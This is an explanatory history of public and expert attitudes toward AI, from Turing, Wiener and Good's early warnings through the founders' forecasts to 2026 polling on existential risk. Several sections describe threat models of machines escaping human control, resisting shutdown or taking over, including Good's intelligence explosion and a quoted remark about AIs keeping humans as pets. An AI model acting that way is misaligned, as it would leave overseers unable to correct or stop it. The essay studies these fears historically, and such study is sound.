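# How public and expert attitudes toward artificial intelligence moved from early optimism to fear of losing control, 1950s to 2026

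## What counts as a change in attitude, and how it can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that requires intelligence when people do it. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name for a 1956 summer workshop, and people began forecasting how such machines would affect the world at about the same time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

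Comparing Simon's forecast with the polling is a poor way to measure a change in attitude. Simon was an expert predicting what machines would be able to do and when, while the pollsters asked ordinary adults about danger. Someone could agree with Simon's forecast and also share the worry. Good evidence of a change would be two surveys, years apart, that put the same question to the same kind of people. Almost no such evidence on the question of human control exists from before the past decade or so.

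### Four beliefs that people run together

People use "optimistic" and "worried" loosely when they talk about AI. They may have in mind any of these:

1. how soon capable machines will come;
2. whether those machines will do good on balance;
3. whether they will take jobs or invade privacy;
4. whether people can keep control of them.

A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has spent decades predicting early arrival dates for machines far more intelligent than people, and he looks forward to such machines. Someone else can think they are a century away and still doubt that anyone could control them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expects AI to speed up science and help build better AI, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Yet in September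 2026 he agreed with the heads of two rival companies that it was time to pace AI development, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported.

The public also mixes these beliefs. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop it completely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that among people who expected a "very positive" impact from AI, 43 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

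People who worry about harm from AI can mean different things by it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. So a majority of the people who fear AI may mostly fear how other people will use it. When another pollster asked voters whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption, according to *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Views about work are also mixed. In the CBS News poll, more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall.

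Some researchers now measure these beliefs separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, uses separate groups of questions on loss of control, the replacement of workers, and AI's overall effect on society. Most polls separate the beliefs less carefully, and a single "good or bad?" question can't show which of the four changed.

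### The basic terms

*Human-level AI* means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Surveys of researchers often use a stricter standard, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Superintelligence* means a system far better than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. All three terms describe only ability, so a system could meet the definition of superintelligence and still be perfectly obedient.

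*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. *Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Either can exist without the other. A runaway system might wreck only one company's network, while people in full command of an AI could use it to make a weapon that kills everyone. A poll limited to extinction leaves out the case in which humanity survives but has no say in its future.

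*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a common name for roughly human-level AI. It also separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when products and workplaces widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. In its example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

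### Whose attitude

The field had only a handful of founders, and a few of them supplied most of the famous quotations. Working researchers are far more numerous. Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 who had published in leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they also need to keep investors happy. Officials have to consider voters and rival countries, and they disagree among themselves: in autumn 2026 President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Journalists mostly report other people's attitudes, but they choose which ones to report. The public has the least technical information of these groups.

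The differences between groups can be as large as a change over time. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked three groups when an AI model would reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at forecasting) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. A history that begins with AI's founders and ends with poll respondents would therefore find a "change" even if nobody had changed their mind. The average opinion within a single group can also shift this way, as new researchers join and old ones retire.

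### The records and their limits

Predictions are the most convenient evidence for the early decades because they come with a name and a date, and often with a claim definite enough to check. But they don't show how many colleagues agreed. People also repeat bold forecasts for decades and forget cautious ones, so the forecasts still quoted probably make past opinion look more confident than it was. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in which forecasters tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. The finding rests on a small dataset, but it is a reason not to read too much into any one forecast of "within twenty years".

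Press coverage shows which hopes and fears were in circulation. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024) looks back at "Will the computer outwit man?", an article by Gilbert Burck in the October 1964 issue of the business magazine *Fortune*. Burck found scientists who expected an era of intelligent problem-solving machines, along with fears of mass unemployment and even the end of civilization. Burck himself worried that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, including moral ones. An article like this shows that some people were worried in 1964, but not how common the worry was.

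A larger body of articles helps somewhat. In a *content analysis*, researchers count themes or tones in many texts by fixed rules so they can compare decades. But they are still counting what editors chose to print, and readers may have skipped it or disagreed with it.

Fiction is even weaker evidence. A film about murderous machines shows that the idea was available and that it sold tickets. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who brought up *Terminator* when he talked about AI, but whose main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Someone measuring attitudes by counting references to the film would have recorded him as afraid of robot uprisings.

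Only surveys can put a number on how common a belief is. They are also easy to misread.

### Reading a survey number

A survey's accuracy depends first on how it chooses people. Even if a pollster picks adults at random, chance will push the result a little off the true figure. For an answer that about half the population would give, the usual margin of error is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults about AI in daily life that August, which gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points. Pew's published margin is 1.8. A small difference like this is expected when pollsters weight a survey, because counting some answers more than others to make the sample match the population slightly reduces precision.

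That margin covers only chance. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) had a bigger sample, 5,154 adults, but it was not drawn at random. A market research company filled quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region online, and the researchers then reweighted the answers. Quotas can't guarantee that people who answer online surveys think like those who don't, even when they produce the right number of, for example, older women in the South.

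A self-selected sample can be much more misleading. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median estimate among AI researchers was a 5 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked an adapted version of the same question before and after the event. Even a wide gap between that audience and the researchers would be poor evidence that opinion had moved, because people who attend an event about AI and extinction don't represent any wider group. Researchers also select themselves, though less obviously, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of the field may overrepresent people who are optimistic about its potential.

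Answers can also differ because of how a question is phrased, which is called a *wording effect*. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The 40-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that people became less worried between the polls, because someone can honestly be concerned about a possible threat without thinking the risk is high.

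The choice of cutoff matters as much. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together, and Common Dreams put the total in a headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the "moderate" group, the total would have been 37 percent.

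Respondents without an opinion can also distort comparisons between polls. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, which leaves almost no one undecided. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 39 percent saw a negative effect on society and 11 percent a positive one. The other half weren't sure or didn't answer. Different phrasing may explain some of the gap, but how easily respondents could say "don't know" probably explains much of the apparent firmness of opinion in the ABC poll. The order of the answers can matter too, so Pew rotates the first two options on its question about AI in daily life.

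Question wording also affects specialists' answers. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Such machines should be most of the way to automating every job, so the difference between the questions seems too small to justify a 69-year gap. A question's wording can also be lost when its results are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked a panel of experts what share of their fellow panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The average guess was 23 percent. The institute first published this as though it were the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected, according to updates posted under its *Introducing LEAP*.

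*Salience* is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, as distinct from what they say about it when asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. By October, in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote. These figures do not establish a surge in salience, because voters can call any number of issues very important but can name only two as their top two. AI also ranked only eleventh of the sixteen issues Pew listed, far behind the economy at 84 percent. A widespread fear can have low salience, and its salience can rise even if no more people come to share it.

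The last difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and they answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 70 percent. The *median* is the middle answer, 5 percent. The *mean* is the sum divided by five:

$$\frac{0+1+5+10+70}{5} = 17.2$$

The mean is more than three times the median, and higher than four of the five answers, because one person answered 70. If that person moves from 70 to 90, the mean rises to 21.2 and the median doesn't change. If the middle person moves from 5 to 10 instead, the median doubles but the mean rises only to 18.2. The 2023 researcher survey had a similar gap on the extinction question, with a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5. Comparing one year's mean with another year's median can therefore create a false rise in alarm or hide a real one.

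These problems are smaller when a survey team repeats its own questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the researcher surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used almost the same questionnaire, and the group's *FAQ* lists a fourth round in 2024. Public polling has a shorter history. Reuters/Ipsos began asking whether AI's effect on society was good or bad only in March 2026, so the "highest share" of negative answers it announced that September was the highest in about six months. Comparable polling on loss of control is also recent. For the 1950s through the 1990s, the evidence on that question is mostly what particular people wrote. Such writing can show that a fear existed, and sometimes who held it, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people shared it.

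## Early arguments that machines might escape control, 1950 to 1965

The fear that machines will come to rule people is older than the computer. The blogger lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts a timeline of such ideas in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy every one of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, robots kill every human except one man. From 1942 on, Isaac Asimov wrote about robots with three built-in laws meant to keep them harmless and obedient, and in many of his plots the laws go wrong.

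Between 1951 and 1965, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good made the case outside fiction that machines might escape control. Their arguments weren't entirely independent, because Turing and Good had discussed intelligent machines while breaking German codes together during the Second World War.

### Turing's radio talk

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) disputed the common belief that nobody can make a machine think. He thought that if someone did, such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's views on intelligent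 machines, points out that he had in mind intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

Turing made this prediction about control in the 1951 talk, though writers often credit it to his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". That paper is about whether a machine could think, and it proposes a test in which the machine answers questions by teleprinter.

In his short argument, Turing gave reasons to expect that machines would become cleverer than people, but did not explain why being cleverer would put them in charge. Machines might seize control, or people might hand it over because the machines made better decisions, and these are very different dangers.

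Turing was less definite in another broadcast that year. He imagined that people might stay in charge of the machines, perhaps by cutting their power when it mattered, but said that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He still wanted to build the machines, and he didn't think any of this was close. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium". *Mocking AI Panic* joins that date to his sentence about machines taking control, but the two come from different talks.

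### Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His early warnings were largely about work. In his 1950 book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labor. He had already described a second problem in an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, writing that machines would carry out the requests people actually made "and not what we ought to ask them to do" (quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*).

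Wiener did not yet think that machines themselves were much of a threat. In a paper from about 1952, he called the dangers "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel, who became his best-known critic, later commented on the paper. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, contrasted its calm with Wiener's later alarm, which came after machines had begun to learn.

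In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine might not always stay under its maker's control. He thought most people believed it would, because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His main example against this view was a checkers program developed by IBM.

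A simple program of this kind gives each possible move a score:

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures a feature of the position, such as the pieces gained or how freely they can move, and each weight $w$ sets how much that feature counts. If the weights never change, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent can find a trick that beats it every time. A learning program periodically reviews past games and calculates which weights would have best fitted the wins. Its programmer writes the rule for revising the weights but doesn't choose the resulting weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better than their programmers, and their tactics could be quite unforeseen. They had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers, although the makers could still have switched them off.

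Wiener then explained why turning a machine off might not be enough. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles work, but the brain gets no signals about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. An off switch is similarly useless to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could make enough unsalable bottles to bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

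The third part of Wiener's argument was that he expected machines to carry out their instructions to the letter, as talismans grant wishes in stories. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. If we can't interfere once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His most serious case was nuclear war. A machine could not learn when to launch missiles from real nuclear wars, because nobody would be left to teach it, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win in the games but destroyed the country.

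Wiener was worried about machines that are fast, hard to predict and given a slightly wrong goal, all at once. If such a machine were slow, people would have time to notice the wrong goal and correct it, and if the goal were exactly right, it wouldn't need correcting. His argument doesn't require a machine to be cleverer than people in general, or to want anything.

Wiener also made a weaker argument, based on slavery. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines improved. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener offered no reason to think that a machine would.

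He was cautious about timing. He thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time, and he declined to say when a machine would play master chess, though friends of his expected it within 10 to 25 years. He asked scientists to imagine where the new powers might lead and to give up the assumption that faster is always better, but he did not ask anyone to stop their work.

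### Did Samuel answer him?

Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

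This is a reasonable answer to the argument about slaves. If a machine has only the wishes its programmer gave it, it is unlike a Greek philosopher enslaved in a Roman household, and Wiener should have explained where rebellious wishes would come from.

Samuel's reply weakens the rest of Wiener's article much less, because it addresses where a machine's behavior comes from, while Wiener was concerned with whether anyone can foresee that behavior in time. The final weights in the checkers program did follow from Samuel's rules, but he still had to run the program to find out what they were. Wiener's problem begins with what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", which a machine derives from its programmer's intentions. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no purpose except its owner's, and it ruins him by pursuing that purpose. Wiener's genies are dangerous because they take instructions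 literally, so Samuel's point that machines follow their instructions does not answer the warning.

Samuel even supplied evidence for the point about speed. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation of why his checkers program now consistently beat him. Samuel said the program used no technique unknown to people, but did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Someone who needs years to check a decision can't supervise a machine that makes it in seconds. That is harmless in checkers, but it would matter a great deal if the machine controlled missiles.

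Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had doubts about this defense. He recalled a cliché from computing conferences that a computer will do only what its programmers have told it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners, but was becoming less convincing now that programs could play checkers and find proofs that their programmers might not have thought of.

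Samuel had a better argument, which Burck set out at length. Samuel held that people must understand intelligence better before they can make a machine more intelligent, and that their ability to control the machine will grow with their understanding. If that is right, capability can never get far ahead of control. He accepted that programs might one day design better machines, but only after people had shown them how.

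Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. Someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, out of artificial nerve cells whose connections strengthen with success, and it might act independently of people. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built a much simpler machine of this kind, the Perceptron, which learned to recognize letters and numbers. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy. But as Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, engineers did learn to train artificial neural networks for many jobs without understanding what happens between input and output. Samuel's best argument wrongly assumed that capable machines would have to wait for such understanding.

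Wiener and Samuel probably agreed more than their exchange in *Science* suggests. In a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he attributed it to people's "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. If humans ended up less smart than their machines, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination. Samuel also blamed people rather than computers when things went wrong, but he and Wiener disagreed about how likely people were to make such a mistake.

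### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener saw danger in machines at any level of ability, but Good was interested in what would happen if that level started to rise by itself. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) said that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. This might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

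Three years later Good described how this might happen. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, but added that his expectations might be wrong.

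The best-known version is his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The argument takes up only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
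4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument assumes that someone can build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people can already make human brains more cheaply. Good replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

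The third step holds up fairly well. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is by definition much better than people at design, so if a better machine is possible at all, it should be able to produce one. The fourth step needs more, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is then

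$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots = 2$$

and it stops at two units however many redesigns there are. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, or at least not so quickly. Good did consider whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In 1962 he called it "odds on" that there was none, but that was a bet, and he didn't argue for it.

Sceptics still attack this step of the argument. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman objects that present systems get better at pursuing goals that people set, and that nobody has explained how this process would produce new concepts at an ever faster pace. He traces the extinction warning to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who took up Good's argument, but Good had mentioned extermination 24 years earlier.

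The condition in the fifth step shows that Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. But they could trust its advice only if it was already docile, and by then they would have solved much of the problem. Wiener had just argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence don't go together, and Good's plan needed a machine with a great deal of both.

Good still wanted the machine built soon. His article begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, thinks Good believed that only better thinking could solve humanity's problems, such as war and the nuclear arms race. That fits what Good wrote in 1962, when he said he eventually wanted a single great machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into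 conflict. He supposed that if the first two machines were American and Russian, they would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine might exterminate humanity, and also that humanity might not survive without one, so he doesn't fit the usual division into optimists and pessimists. Whether to build the machine then depends on which risk is larger, and he could change his mind about that without changing his argument.

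Good later changed his mind. In 1998, when he was in his early eighties, the computer society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. According to Barrat, Good recalled his sentence about survival, said that it dated from the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". Good thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

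The notes are good evidence only of Good's own views, since nobody read them out at the ceremony and Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew they existed. "Suspects" is also a tentative word. His view of rivalry between nations had changed most. In 1962 he hoped that the machines would settle this rivalry by merging, but by 1998 he thought that the rivalry would prevent people from keeping control.

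### Who listened

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". Lukeprog's timeline, which is admittedly incomplete, lists only Turing and Good between 1950 and 1965. It omits Wiener's article. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a later post on the same forum, describes a striking overlap between the article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. People who worried about AI decades later apparently arrived at some of Wiener's points without having read him.

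Radio listeners and a panel in Manchester heard Turing's remark, but a journal printed the talk only after his death, in a series for documents that were "not readily available". Good spoke to engineers and wrote for specialists.

Wiener, the exception, had decided to give his warnings "the greatest publicity", as he put it in his 1956 autobiography (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017), and he got a good deal of it. A *Freethink* article, from a project that collects past panics about technology and is sceptical of them, shows newspaper coverage of his views, including the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and a 1960 story reporting that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. His alarming conclusion therefore had a fairly large audience, but far fewer people seem to have discussed the reasons for it. The press was also selective; the *New York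 Times* had turned down two drafts of his 1949 essay.

People in computing usually responded to such warnings with impatience. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told readers of a social science journal that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His employer sold computers and did not want to frighten its customers, but his comments on Wiener almost twenty years later suggest that he meant it. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. According to Burck, some computer people complained that this assumed the machines' owners were "vastly stupid" or bent on destroying themselves. Burck found the warning one-sided but thought that only fools would ignore it, and he reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

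Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, said in the report that accompanied Wiener's 1964 interview that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river from flowing to the sea. He thought it more sensible to build dams and control the flow. He granted that computers, like knives, could be dangerous in irresponsible hands.

Wiener died a few weeks after the interview appeared. In 1981 an editor asked Samuel to comment on his old paper about automatic machinery. Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also conceded that computers had become far more powerful than Wiener had expected. In a draft, he added that if Wiener had foreseen this, his obsession would have been even greater.

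## The founders' confident predictions and what became of them, 1955 to 1980

While Wiener and Good worried about what capable machines might do to people, most researchers trying to build them were more interested in how soon they would succeed. The forecasts that writers still quote come mainly from Simon, his collaborator Allen Newell, and Marvin Minsky, who helped McCarthy plan the 1956 workshop. Most of the dates they predicted were wrong by decades.

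### Dartmouth and the ten-year predictions

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to study the subject for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. They gave no date for human-level AI and hoped only for a significant advance that summer on one or more of a handful of problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They treated self-improvement as an ordinary research topic, whereas Good later expected it to end in an intelligence explosion that might exterminate humanity.

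The founders also underestimated how much the limits of their computers mattered. They wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was their inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines. In 1961 Minsky still considered it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, points out that a Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

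The dated predictions began with a lecture that Simon wrote with Newell and gave in November 1957. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He admitted that successful programs of this kind were still very few. Then he made four predictions for the next ten years:

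| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996, if the Robbins conjecture counts as important |
| A computer will write music that critics find to have considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; arguably the 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about what programs are like | Not so far |

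The chess prediction has the clearest date of fulfillment, 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It took forty years instead of the predicted ten.

The date the prediction about mathematics came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 William McCune's theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few people outside the field had heard of the conjecture.

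Simon's prediction about music is hard to score because critics disagree. A competent judge had already told him that pieces composed by a computer at the University of Illinois were aesthetically interesting. In the 1990s some listeners mistook music by David Cope's composing program for Bach. In psychology, researchers use computer models, but most theories aren't programs.

Simon's best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, first appeared in 1960, and he repeated it in a book in 1965. In the 1960 version he immediately went on to explain which jobs people would keep, using the economic idea of comparative advantage. If a machine handles invoices fifty times as fast as a clerk but digs ditches only twice as fast as a laborer, an employer with a limited number of machines will put them on invoices and keep people digging, although the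 machines are better at both.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about high-level machine intelligence. He is right about cost, because the term requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, so the passage doesn't withdraw Simon's incorrect prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by about 1980.

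Minsky was usually vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A generation of 25 or 30 years would have ended in the 1990s, when the best machines could beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

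### The *Life* article of 1970

The shortest of the famous forecasts included a warning about control. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, described Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned its own movements around a few rooms. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", one that could grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. Other researchers thought this schedule too optimistic, and many estimated 15 years instead.

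In the article, Minsky also fears that the process could get out of control. He dismisses unplugging the machine, because switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the Americans at the Russians' mercy. He says that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

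If Minsky said all this, one of the field's leaders believed both that human-level AI was very close and that people might not be able to control it. But he denied making the forecast of three to eight years. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, said that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that nobody had shown Darrach the robot working, because the team was changing computers during his visit. Darrach nonetheless describes hurrying after the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour. He also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

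It isn't clear whether Minsky also denied the remark about pets. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. McCorduck (2019), who knew the founders, recalls in her memoir *This Could Be Important* that Ed Fredkin, then at MIT, said more than forty years earlier that mature AIs would find people dull and might keep them as pets. Both men may have said it. The remark is fair evidence that people at MIT in the 1970s talked about losing control of AI, perhaps half in jest, but it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

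Minsky later summed up his view at the time with McCarthy's line that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. That may be hindsight, because the earliest version of the line Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, when McCarthy said it would take five to 500 years and "1.7 Einsteins".

### Why the early programs were encouraging, and why they stalled

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) attacked the field's claims but also recorded its successes. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that derives mathematics from logic. Two years later the three had a program called the General Problem Solver, which repeatedly compared its present position with the goal and picked an operation that would reduce the difference. It could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries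 and cannibals safely across a river. Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

A few years earlier, computers had done little but arithmetic, and proving theorems had been work for clever people. The founders had a handful of quick successes and no history of failure, so they had some reason to expect more successes. Many of them also believed that all intelligent behavior rested on a few general principles, which they could discover by studying chess as easily as anything else. If they had been right, writing a good chess program would have been most of the work of writing one that could practice medicine or translate well.

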